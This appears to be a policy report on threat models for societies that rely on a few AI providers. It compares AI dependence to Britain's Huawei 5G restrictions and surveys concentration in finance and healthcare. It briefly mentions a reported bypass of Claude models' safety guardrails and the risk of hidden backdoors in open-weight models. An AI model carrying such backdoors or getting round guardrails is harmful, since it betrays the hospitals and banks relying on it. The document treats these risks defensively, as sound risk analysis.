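# Threat models for societies that depend on a few AI model providers

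## What is a threat model, and what counts as depending on a few AI providers?

A threat model is a structured account of what someone wants to protect, who could harm it, how, and with what result. Engineers write threat models for banking software, and governments have written them for telephone networks. The method also works for a country whose hospitals, banks, ministries and armed forces rely on AI models from a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China. A provider is a company that develops such a model and offers it to others. Its home state is the state whose laws and officials can direct it.

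Four things could go wrong for a country that depends on a few AI providers. Someone could read or collect its people's inputs to the models without their agreement (interception). Someone could deliberately make a model stop, degrade or act against its users (sabotage). The provider could openly end or restrict the model's use, by choice or under orders (withdrawal of access). A supplier or its government could extract concessions because the country would lose more than they would if the relationship ended (leverage).

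Withdrawal has already happened. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The order was reportedly a response to a way of bypassing the models' safety guardrails, which exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

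### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, defines threat modelling in its *threat modeling* glossary entry as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of something, such as a piece of data or a whole system. In practice a threat model has five parts: an asset, an actor, a capability, a route and an outcome.

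Suppose a commuter locks a bicycle outside a station every morning. The asset is the bicycle, and the actor is a thief. The thief's capability is a pair of bolt cutters, and the route is to cut the thin cable lock at the unlit end of the rack. The outcome is that the commuter loses the bicycle and is stranded across town.

The thief with the cutters is the threat. NIST's definition of a threat, reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, covers any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, including by denying service. The cable lock is the vulnerability, a weakness that the thief could exploit. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines risk as typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. A thicker lock reduces the vulnerability but not the threat. With the same lock and the same thief, a commuter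 who lives beside a bus stop runs a smaller risk than one who has no other way to work, because the theft does less harm.

NIST's guide lists external service providers among the places where an organisation may have vulnerabilities. Relying on a provider is a vulnerability in this sense, whether or not anyone intends to exploit it. A threat model for AI therefore includes the provider, its employees, its home state and outside intruders as possible actors, which does not imply that any of them intends harm. In the June 2026 case, the actor was the home state, its capability was export-control law, and the provider was the route. Analysts often draw such entries as an attack tree, a diagram that links a harmful outcome to the routes that could lead to it.

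### One request, from a hospital to a model and back

For example, a doctor at a Dutch hospital might use an AI tool to turn ward notes into a discharge letter. The tool sends the notes to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers and which customers reach over a network. In this example, the provider and the cloud company are both American, but the server is in Frankfurt.

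| Step | Who holds the text | Who controls the model | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor enters the notes | The hospital | The provider, at a distance | Dutch and EU law |
| The notes cross the network, encrypted | Network operators, who cannot read them | The provider | The law of each country on the path |
| The server decrypts the notes and runs the model | The cloud company | The provider chooses the version, its standing instructions and its filters; the cloud company runs the machines | German and EU law, because of where the server stands; US law, because of who owns it and who made the model |
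| The provider or cloud company keeps a copy, if the contract allows | Whichever of them keeps it | The provider | US law and EU data-protection law |
| The letter enters the patient's record | The hospital, plus anyone who kept a copy | The provider, for the next request | Dutch and EU law for the record; US law for copies in American hands |

The cloud company is easy to overlook. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, other companies own the vast majority of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's computing power, while Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's. The big cloud companies also sell access to these models directly, in which case the developer may lack operational control over the chips involved, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.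 Whether the provider ever holds the hospital's text can depend on which company the hospital signed with, and on what terms.

American law appears in the Frankfurt row for two reasons, and moving the server to Amsterdam would remove neither. First, American authorities may be able to obtain the text. Naomi Haefner, a professor at the business school IMD, argued in The National in September 2026 that the law governing the company matters more than where the data is, since the US Cloud Act in some circumstances lets American authorities compel a US cloud company to hand over data stored in Europe. Second, American export rules may cover use of the model. Until June 2026, foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, but the order to Anthropic extended the export doctrine to a running model.

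Now suppose the hospital downloads an open-weight model and installs it on its own machines. Anyone may copy and run such a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The notes never leave the building, the hospital decides which version runs and for how long, and Dutch and EU law govern the whole exchange. The developer and its home state have no ordinary means of reading the notes or switching off the copy.

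The hospital is still exposed in some ways. It did not train the model, so it inherits any flaws from training, possibly including a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. The home state can also stop the next version from coming out. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries which treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against Washington would be exposed if Beijing changed its mind.

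Size is also an obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, not counting the memory needed to process patients' notes. A hospital would more likely run a smaller model or rent a cloud company's servers. If it rents, the hospital still chooses which version to run, but the cloud company and its home state go back into the table.

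### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security analysts sort harms by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes its definitions of these from US law. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is the disruption of access to information or to a system. Interception damages confidentiality, sabotage mainly damages integrity, and withdrawal of access damages availability. Sabotage that makes a model stop also damages availability but, unlike withdrawal, is unannounced.

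NIST rates confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high by how much harm their loss would do. In one of its examples, a power plant's control system holds live sensor readings and office paperwork. Leaked readings would harm nobody, so managers mark their confidentiality "not applicable", but false or missing readings could cut power to a military base, so integrity and availability rate high. The whole system then takes the highest rating of anything it contains. This rule is awkward for AI. A hospital may adopt a model for letters, where a day's outage is a nuisance, and later use the same model to sort emergency calls. Everything in the system would then need the protection that the emergency calls need.

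Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply the three properties to AI systems. Confidentiality covers the weights, the training data, and what users type and receive. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the model, its training data or the machines it runs on. They use "sabotage" only for attacks that make a model worse, and "subversion" for attacks that plant hidden behaviour in it. The wider sense of sabotage above includes both.

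They also judge that the market already protects availability, because a provider loses revenue and customers during an outage. That is a fair account of breakdowns, but it does not cover an order from the home state, which the provider must obey however much revenue it loses. Woodward and Rogoyski find that existing continuity plans had not allowed for a withdrawal that the provider cannot fix.

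The word "unauthorised" is ambiguous when more than one government is involved. NIST wrote for federal agencies, which all answer to the same government. If American officials lawfully obtain a Dutch patient's notes, American law has authorised the disclosure but the hospital has not. Whether this is a breach of confidentiality depends on whose permission counts, so a threat model for a dependent society has to say at the outset that "unauthorised" means without the permission of that society and its users.

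Leverage fits none of the three properties. If a minister drops a tax on a foreign provider for fear of losing its models, there has been no leak, tampering or outage, and a security audit would find nothing wrong. The asset is the country's freedom to decide, and the fear of losing access harms it even if access is never cut off. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone was enough to push Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

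### When use becomes dependence

Haefner proposes a quick test for companies, which is to ask how much of their business would stop if their AI vendor vanished tomorrow. It is a good first question, but it leaves out how long the outage lasts, and a service can stop for an hour without harming anyone.

Substitution time, S, is how long a service needs to replace a lost model with one that works well enough. W is the longest the service can safely go without one. The service depends on the model when S is greater than W; otherwise it only uses it. For the discharge letters, S might be a few weeks, since the hospital has to sign a new contract, connect the software and test the replacement on its own cases. But doctors can type letters themselves, which doesn't shorten S but extends W to perhaps months, as long as enough doctors have the time. If the hospital has instead cut its night staff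 because a model answers the emergency line, W is only minutes and the hospital depends heavily on the model, though it may send it far less text than it does for the letters.

Evidence on switching suggests that much current business use of AI falls short of dependence. Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, reported in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that 52% of its customers who use Anthropic or OpenAI use both. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reported that by October changing models was getting even easier and buyers had the advantage in contract negotiations. But these are mostly software buyers. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify by department in October. A programmer can try another model in an afternoon, while a hospital that must first show a new model is safe for patients needs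 longer.

S also varies with the threat. If Anthropic's servers fail, a customer who already pays for OpenAI's models can switch to them, so S is close to zero. If the US government restricts all advanced American models, that customer loses the backup too. The June 2026 order covered one company, and foreign users waited 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, for the more widely used of the two models to come back. A backup can also rely on the same infrastructure as the model it replaces. For example, Google, which sells its own Gemini models, supplies much of the computing power behind Claude.

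### How few providers are there?

The leading American providers in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI (whose models run ChatGPT), Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The prominent Chinese providers are Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all of which have published the weights of well-known models. France's Mistral is the best-known European provider, but fewer than 1% of US firms pay for it, according to Ramp.

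The most recent figures on business use come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a monthly update from Ramp's lead economist. In October 2026, 44.8% of US businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI. These figures count paying customers, however little each one spends, so they are not market shares. They add up to more than the total because a business can pay several providers. Since only 56.8% paid for AI, at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about half of the businesses that buy AI.

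Surveys of larger companies show a few American providers taking most of the business, but differ on which one leads. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use in live products, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Another venture firm, a16z, estimated from its own survey that OpenAI had about 56% of enterprise spending. Usage and spending are different measures, and the market has changed since Menlo's survey in mid-2025, so neither survey settles the order.

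Open-weight models have a small share, at least among American firms. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that 3.6% of businesses used routing platforms, the services through which its customers usually reach such models. Ramp thinks the share using open-weight models is lower, because those platforms also sell closed models. But the 3.6% would not include firms that run downloaded weights on their own machines, since they don't pay a routing platform.

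The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each AI developer used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a company's total capacity. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain (Google DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so OpenAI may not have used more than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier models, so a cloud company's share of the chips is a poor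 measure of how much hospitals or banks depend on it.

Concentration is greater by country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the two countries account for nearly all of the computing power used for training, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026. That database covers only selected models, so it provides little evidence about the smaller ones that a hospital might run for itself. For now, a country that wants two frontier providers based in different countries has few options beyond an American company and a Chinese one.

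## How did governments model dependence on telecoms suppliers?

A few years earlier, European governments faced a similarly short list of suppliers for mobile networks. When operators began to build 5G networks, the main equipment makers were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Huawei of China. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, analysed what could go wrong if the country relied too heavily on one of them. Its analysis is probably the most detailed published threat model of a country's dependence on technology suppliers.

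### Four outcomes and the routes to them

In its *Summary of the NCSC's security analysis for the UK telecoms sector* (2020), the NCSC worked backwards from four possible harms to the country. These were disruption, in which networks stop or degrade; espionage, in which someone reads the traffic or the data behind it; pre-positioning, in which an intruder gains access now to use later, with no visible effect at first; and national-scale supplier dependence, in which the country could no longer run or secure its networks without one company.

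A country can come to depend on one dominant telecoms supplier without an attack or a national decision, if each operator sensibly chooses good, cheap equipment. The NCSC forecast that without government intervention Britain could become nationally dependent on Huawei within three years.

The analysts built an attack tree by working down from each outcome to the routes that could lead to it. They scored each route on its cost to the attacker, complexity, risk of discovery, impact, and whether the attacker could repeat it. Then they carried the scores back up the tree to see which routes mattered most.

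Suppose the outcome is a mobile outage across the whole country. The ratings below are invented to show how the method works.

| Route | Cost | Complexity | Risk of discovery | Repeatable? | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit an ordinary fault in one type of base station | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Until operators patch it | Some areas |
| Steal a supplier engineer's login to the network's control systems | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Until the operator notices | Whole country |
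| Plant a hidden function in the supplier's software | High | High | Low until used | Probably only once | Whole country |

In a typical attack tree, the cost of a route is the sum of the steps it requires, and the cost of the attack is that of the cheapest route. Suppose an attacker could cause a national outage either by stealing the login that outside engineers use, for £60,000, and getting past a second security check, for £40,000, or by planting a hidden function for £5 million. The outage would cost £100,000, and a government that spent heavily on hunting for hidden functions would not raise that cost. If operators stopped outside engineers from logging in, the cost would rise fiftyfold, provided that no other cheap route exists.

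An attacker could also use the stolen login for espionage and pre-positioning. A route that leads to several outcomes can be worth closing first even if it is not the worst route to any of them. The scores are expert judgements, though, so they leave out any route the experts did not think of.

### Faults, planted functions and access

In the supply-chain branch of its tree, the NCSC separated faults that a supplier accidentally leaves in its equipment from functions that someone plants there on purpose. The public argument about Huawei was largely about planted functions. Accidental faults may be more practical for attackers, because any intruder can use them, whichever country the supplier comes from, and the supplier can truthfully say they were unintentional.

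Suppliers also have access to live networks. Their engineers log in to repair equipment, and under a managed-services contract they run parts of an operator's network day to day. An engineer, or anyone who stole an engineer's login, could read or disrupt traffic without planting a backdoor.

The NCSC also considered how a supplier might leave. In a managed exit, operators replace the equipment on a timetable they can keep, while in an unmanaged exit, supply or support ends suddenly with the equipment still in use. A government that rushes a managed exit can make it resemble an unmanaged one. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, British ministers argued that a shorter timetable for removing Huawei would increase the risk of disruption to mobile networks.

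The NCSC found that reducing one of these risks would probably increase another. Banning a distrusted supplier lowers the chance of a planted function but leaves the country with fewer suppliers, so a fault at any one of them affects more people. Adding suppliers spreads that risk but gives operators more equipment to check and more outside engineers to supervise.

### High-risk vendors and the 35 per cent cap

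On 28 January 2020 the NCSC (2020) turned this analysis into advice for operators. The advice set out criteria for a "high-risk vendor", a supplier whose presence increases the risk to the nation. The criteria cover the vendor's scale in British and foreign networks, the quality and openness of its engineering, its past behaviour, its ability to keep supplying, and its ownership and location. On ownership and location, the NCSC asked how far the home state can influence the vendor, formally or informally, and whether that state has offensive cyber capabilities it might use against British interests. It also asked whether the home state's security laws allow outside direction that conflicts with British law.

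A vendor can meet most of these criteria without having done anything wrong. The NCSC classed Huawei as high risk because it already had a large share of the British market, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could oblige it to act against Britain, and the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on Britain. It did not cite a planted function among its reasons, but it did cite American sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supplies, and the company's poor engineering. In 2019 the board overseeing British inspection of Huawei's products reported "no material progress" on technical problems it had raised a year earlier. The NCSC also warned operators not to assume that all high-risk vendors are Chinese.

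The NCSC's advice depended on the part of the network. The core contains the central systems that identify subscribers, direct their traffic and store their data. The access network is the masts or fibre lines that connect people to the core. The NCSC judged that nobody could manage the risk of a high-risk vendor in the core, so it advised operators to exclude such vendors from the core and from the systems that manage and secure the network. It also advised excluding them from government networks and safety-related systems.

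The NCSC allowed a high-risk vendor to supply up to 35% of an operator's access network. For 5G, the cap applied to both the operator's expected traffic and its base station sites, so an operator could not comply by giving Huawei only a few very busy sites. Because the cap applied nationally, an operator could still concentrate Huawei equipment in one region. The NCSC described the figure as a balance between the danger from the vendor and the need for several suppliers. It also advised operators never to use two high-risk vendors in one network, because it believed nobody could manage the risk effectively with both present.

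Even within the cap, operators were to use a high-risk vendor only under a safety plan that the NCSC had designed. Huawei was the only company with such a plan. It relied on a Huawei-owned centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff examined the company's products for weaknesses under the NCSC's direction.

### How American sanctions changed the advice

The January advice lasted less than six months. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, but this had limited effect. According to the NCSC's analysis of the sanctions, the rules mostly applied to products with more than 25% American content. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and could design its own chips. On 15 May 2020 the US government extended the rules to chips that Huawei designed and other firms made anywhere in the world with American technology.

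The NCSC expected the rule to disrupt Huawei's supplies within three to twelve months. Huawei could redesign its equipment around other companies' chips or try to build chips without American tools, which the NCSC called "truly Herculean". Either way, British inspectors would be examining hastily changed products, possibly made with tools that nobody outside Huawei had seen.

The American rule also disrupted Britain's inspections of Huawei equipment. The Banbury centre was legally part of Huawei, so Huawei could no longer send it the affected equipment or designs. The NCSC began trying to move the centre into a separate legal entity.

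On 14 July 2020 the NCSC advised operators not to buy 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of US sanctions. It made an exception for fibre broadband, where Nokia and Huawei were the two main suppliers and excluding Huawei would have left only Nokia until a new supplier could grow. The NCSC said it would have recommended excluding Huawei there too in almost any other circumstance. It also rejected the rapid removal of all Huawei equipment because it judged that the risks of replacing so much of the national network at once far outweighed the risk of keeping the equipment.

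Oliver Dowden, the UK minister responsible for telecoms, announced that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and would have until 2027 to remove what they already had. He estimated that this would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years, PoliticsHome reported. A Huawei spokesperson told Telecoms Tech News (2020) that the decision threatened to push up bills and deepen the digital divide.

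A threat model with only Huawei and the Chinese state as actors would have left out the event that ended the January policy, because that event was caused by an ally of Britain that was not targeting British networks.

### What happened to the British policy

The 2020 advice had no legal force. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 allowed the government to issue binding directions, and in October 2022 ministers sent them to 35 operators. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), operators had to remove Huawei from network cores by the end of 2023 and from all public 5G networks by the end of 2027, and cut its share of full-fibre access networks to 35% by October 2023. Operators that fail to comply can be fined up to 10% of turnover.

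The government had already postponed two of those deadlines, the one for the core by eleven months and the one for the fibre cap by three. Donelan (2022), in *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment*, told Parliament that the pandemic and shortages had delayed the work, and that keeping the original dates could have led to significant disruption for millions of customers. The government accepted a distrusted supplier in the core for longer to reduce the risk of outages.

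The 2027 deadline still stands, but outsiders cannot easily check progress towards it. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, said in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it collects reports on operators' progress but holds no list of breaches. The ministry would hold that information and may be able to withhold it on national security grounds. The only visible sign so far concerns network quality. In *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, Tarre (2026) reported one consultant's view that the replacement work had slowed London's 5G and taken longer than expected.

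### The European assessment

In October 2019, three months before the British advice, EU governments published the *EU coordinated risk assessment of the cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2019). Every member state filled in a questionnaire and scored combinations of attacker and harm from 0 to 5. States and state-backed groups scored as the most serious threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The governments then rated the parts of the network, with the core as critical and the masts as high, listed weaknesses, and combined attackers, assets and weaknesses into scenarios.

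Several of these scenarios concern suppliers. In one, a hostile state presses a supplier under its jurisdiction for access to sensitive parts of the network, through deliberate or accidental weaknesses. In another, a subcontractor with administrator rights harms the network because a foreign law requires it or because the subcontractor's staff go rogue. In the dependence scenario, an operator buys much of its sensitive equipment from one supplier, and then commercial trouble or a third state's trade sanctions interrupt deliveries. The supplier concentrates on keeping products coming, and the products become less secure. Seven months later, the new American rule led the NCSC to worry about the same thing happening with Huawei.

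The NCSC counted dependence as an outcome to avoid, while the EU governments listed it as a vulnerability that makes a supplier's failure more likely to do serious damage. On the European view, a country that depends on a flawless and friendly supplier has suffered no harm yet. The British view seems better suited to cases of leverage, in which a government may give in to pressure without any failure or attack. But the member states did recognise a version of this problem in the *EU coordinated risk assessment of the cybersecurity of 5G networks*. They warned that smaller countries and operators have less power to demand better security when there are few suppliers on the market.

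They also cautioned against blaming one company, because a capable state would look for weaknesses in any supplier's products. Replacing Huawei with Ericsson removes the Chinese government's influence over the supplier, but the government's hackers could still attack Ericsson's equipment.

### From phone networks to other sectors

In 2020 the EU followed its assessment with the 5G toolbox, a set of voluntary measures for restricting risky suppliers. Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2* reports that, by most accounts, fewer than half of member states acted on them. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the voluntary approach with binding law through a revised Cybersecurity Act. A European Parliament summary describes a framework for supply-chain risk across 18 critical sectors, including health and banking, and compulsory removal of high-risk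 suppliers from mobile networks.

Under the proposal, the EU would assess a supply chain and identify its key assets. The Commission could then designate a country as a cyber security concern and list suppliers under that country's control. Organisations in the critical sectors could lose the right to use those suppliers' components in key assets and might have to remove any already installed, according to Mondaq. For telecoms, the Commission suggested a 36-month limit.

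EU governments have since weakened the plan. By September they had removed the 36-month deadline, according to Reuters' *European telcos may get more time to phase out high-risk suppliers*, after telecoms executives warned of costs of up to €40 billion. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) reported a similar estimate from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, which was about three times the Commission's own. Operators have an interest in a high estimate because they would pay the costs, but even a third of it would be a large sum. In December, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the governments had also dropped the power to designate whole countries but kept restrictions on individual companies. The governments still have to agree a final text with the European Parliament.

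The proposal extends the telecoms idea to hospitals and banks, but it doesn't clearly cover the AI models they use. That would presumably depend on whether an EU assessment named such models as key assets. The country power could legally have applied to any state outside the EU, but Kitson notes that it was widely understood to be about China. The Commission did not have in mind an EU hospital that relies on an American model.

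### How well does the comparison fit AI?

A threat model based on telecoms would understate the risk of espionage by AI providers. The NCSC was content for government traffic to cross public networks that contained Huawei equipment, because departments secure that traffic themselves and do not trust the network. A customer can't protect text sent to an ordinary hosted model this way. The server has to decrypt the text before the model can process it, so the operator receives a medical record, for example, in readable form.

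It also understates how quickly customers can lose a supplier. A mast on an operator's site keeps working after its maker stops selling. The NCSC noted that in 2020 Huawei offered to set aside enough equipment to cover two British operators' expected needs for five years. Customers can't stockpile a hosted model, so those who lost two Anthropic models in June 2026 could only switch to other models.

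Managed services, in which the supplier's own staff run part of the network, are a closer match to hosted AI models. Because a new sanction could end Huawei's support at short notice, the NCSC told operators to have plans that would let them leave Huawei's managed services immediately, or to leave at once if they could not make such plans. A hospital that uses a hosted model is in much the same position, since the provider runs the model and can change it.

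AI is also harder to inspect. Staff at Banbury could study designs and software that engineers had written, and they still struggled to gain confidence in Huawei's products. A model's behaviour comes from training and is spread across billions or trillions of weights, which inspectors cannot read like code to rule out a hidden function. Testers can try many inputs and researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but neither method can rule one out. Customers of a hosted model usually do not have the weights to examine.

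The core exclusion applies only partly to AI models. International standards name the functions of a mobile core, so the NCSC could list them. An AI model has no such defined set of functions, and how sensitive it is depends on its use, as with the hospital model that moves from letters to emergency calls. The British rule that keeps high-risk vendors out of safety-related systems is easier to apply to AI because it is already based on use.

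A large American AI provider would raise several concerns under the British criteria. It may have a large share of the market, and its home state has strong offensive cyber capabilities and has already used export law to direct a provider. The alliance between the United States and Britain counts in the provider's favour, because the NCSC considered whether a state might use its capabilities against British interests. An order to stop serving foreigners probably wouldn't conflict with British law, so it would mainly be a concern about continuity of supply. The EU criteria consider whether the home state has democratic checks and a data-protection agreement with the EU, which favours American providers over Chinese ones. The criteria do not exempt companies from friendly countries, though an American provider is not equivalent to Huawei.

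AI models are easier to replace than telecoms equipment. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, and they have had to send engineers to the masts to do it. Switching AI models requires no such site visits, and many businesses already pay for two providers. Even a hospital could probably switch in weeks or months. This makes national dependence on one AI company less likely to last than dependence on one telecoms supplier.

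Switching AI providers may not end a customer's dependence on the provider's home state. Operators leaving Huawei could turn to Ericsson and Nokia, both from EU countries, whereas a European hospital leaving one leading American AI provider will mostly find other American ones.

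## How far do essential services depend on the same few models?

A country's dependence on a few AI providers matters more if its hospitals, banks and ministries use the models for essential work, and if many of them use the same model. Regulators have asked British financial firms about both, so the evidence on them is fairly good. For health, energy, government and defence, the evidence is mostly lists of uses, and few of these lists name the underlying model.

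### Office work, decisions and equipment

Much of the AI use that surveys have measured is office work. Of the physicians the American Medical Association surveyed, 66% used some form of AI at work in 2024. About a fifth used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 12% for help with a diagnosis. In government, a 2024 Ernst & Young survey found that 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local ones used AI applications at least several times a week. The survey is cited in *The Invisible Backbone*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI is an advocacy group that wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so it has a reason to stress how much already depends on it.

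Government agencies also use AI to help make decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration uses it when reviewing drug applications, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use it to look for abnormalities in medical images. In both cases, officials can still do the work without AI, but more slowly.

The US armed forces seem to have gone further than hospitals or banks. In 2026 the Pentagon made Maven, a command system from the software company Palantir, a permanent programme so that the whole military could eventually use it. ARI reports that AI tools working on classified data have already provided real-time targeting in US operations in Iran, and cites a Washington Post article that described Anthropic's Claude as central to that campaign.

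There is much less evidence of general-purpose models controlling physical equipment. Energy companies use AI to predict which parts of the grid need maintenance, spot unusual events and plan new lines. Researchers at the US Department of Energy warned in 2024 that large general-purpose models can give different answers to the same question, which is a good reason not to let them control switches and valves.

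Much of the AI that essential services use does not come from the companies that make chatbots. Utilities have long run machine-learning models on readings from sensors and meters, and American banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade. A utility that trained its own model on its meter readings does not depend on OpenAI for it. Surveys that record only whether an organisation uses AI therefore overstate its dependence on the few leading providers.

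Essential services can also depend on AI models through the code in their software. In a 2025 survey cited by ARI, 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day, and their software ends up in every sector. Code that a model wrote keeps running when the model goes offline, so an outage at the provider would not stop a hospital's booking system. But if one model tends to make the same security mistake, the mistake stays in the software that developers wrote with it.

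### What British regulators found about concentration

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey financial firms about AI every two years, and published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of the systems that mattered most to them.

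The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest sellers of model access accounted for 54%. The equivalent figures in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were 73% and 44%. These are shares of relationships, so a large bank's use of a model on every payment counts the same as a small broker's use of one to draft emails.

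The increase may partly reflect changes in the survey itself. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that answered in full, and describe only those firms.

Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). For the most important of these systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. Many firms called their cloud suppliers both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

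Dependence on a few providers looks similar outside Britain. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used DeepSeek's. The top three cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms. OpenAI was also the most common choice among regulators, at 48%, so a regulator investigating a faulty model might be using the same model.

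In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* about reliance on a small number of AI providers. It also warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock.

In January, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach. It urged ministers to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical third parties, the outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed, telling the committee in April that it was already running scenario analyses and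 simulations, including tests for "herding". Both sides accepted that the risk was real but differed on whether the Bank was moving fast enough.

### Three suppliers, one model

Suppose a bank buys fraud screening, a customer-service assistant and a coding tool from three different software companies. All three companies send their text to the same model, hosted by one cloud company, so the bank is less diversified than its supplier list suggests. If the cloud company has an outage, the bank loses all three tools. Staff have to check payments by hand, and customers call to ask where their money is while the assistant that would have taken those calls is down.

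A bank may never learn which model a supplier uses. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that when a sector builds on the same few models, it acquires a shared dependency that no single firm can see or fix.

Suppliers seem to cluster in the way the example assumes. In the Cambridge survey, Amazon's cloud was the most common choice among financial firms, at 46%, and even more common among the vendors that sell to them, at 55%. So a bank that avoids Amazon's cloud still has a fair chance of buying software from a company that uses it.

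According to the February edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), firms often know little about how a vendor's model works, how its performance is changing, or when the vendor plans to update it. By June the consortium, a group of practitioners and academics that advises the Bank and the FCA, had concluded that the concentration comes mainly from the models and the computing power, for which there are few alternatives. Its evidence was a survey of its members' professional network, which is a weak basis for a national estimate, but the results agree with the larger surveys.

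### Ten hospitals and one bad day

Sharing a supplier, even a reliable one, makes it more likely that a country's services all fail at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten hospitals use the same system, the chance is 1%.

| Arrangement | Hospital-days lost per year | Days per year with at least one hospital down | How often all ten are down |
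|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 36.5 | 35 | Effectively never |
| One shared system | 36.5 | 3.65 | 3.65 days a year |
| Ten products, with a fifth of each one's failures coming from a shared cloud | 36.5 | 29 | About once in 500 days |

The expected loss is the same in every row, but failures are easier to absorb when the hospitals' systems are independent. At least one hospital is then in trouble on 35 days a year, compared with 3.65 days when all ten share a system. When only one fails, though, the other nine can take its emergency patients, each treating about 11% more. Three or more would fail together only about once in 24 years. When all ten fail together, none of them can take emergency patients.

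The last row is the realistic case, and it is much closer to the shared system than to the independent ones. The hospitals have bought ten different products, and four-fifths of each product's failures are its own, but the shared fifth brings all ten down about every year and a half. A country that wants to know its exposure needs to find the shared component, because it can learn almost nothing by counting products.

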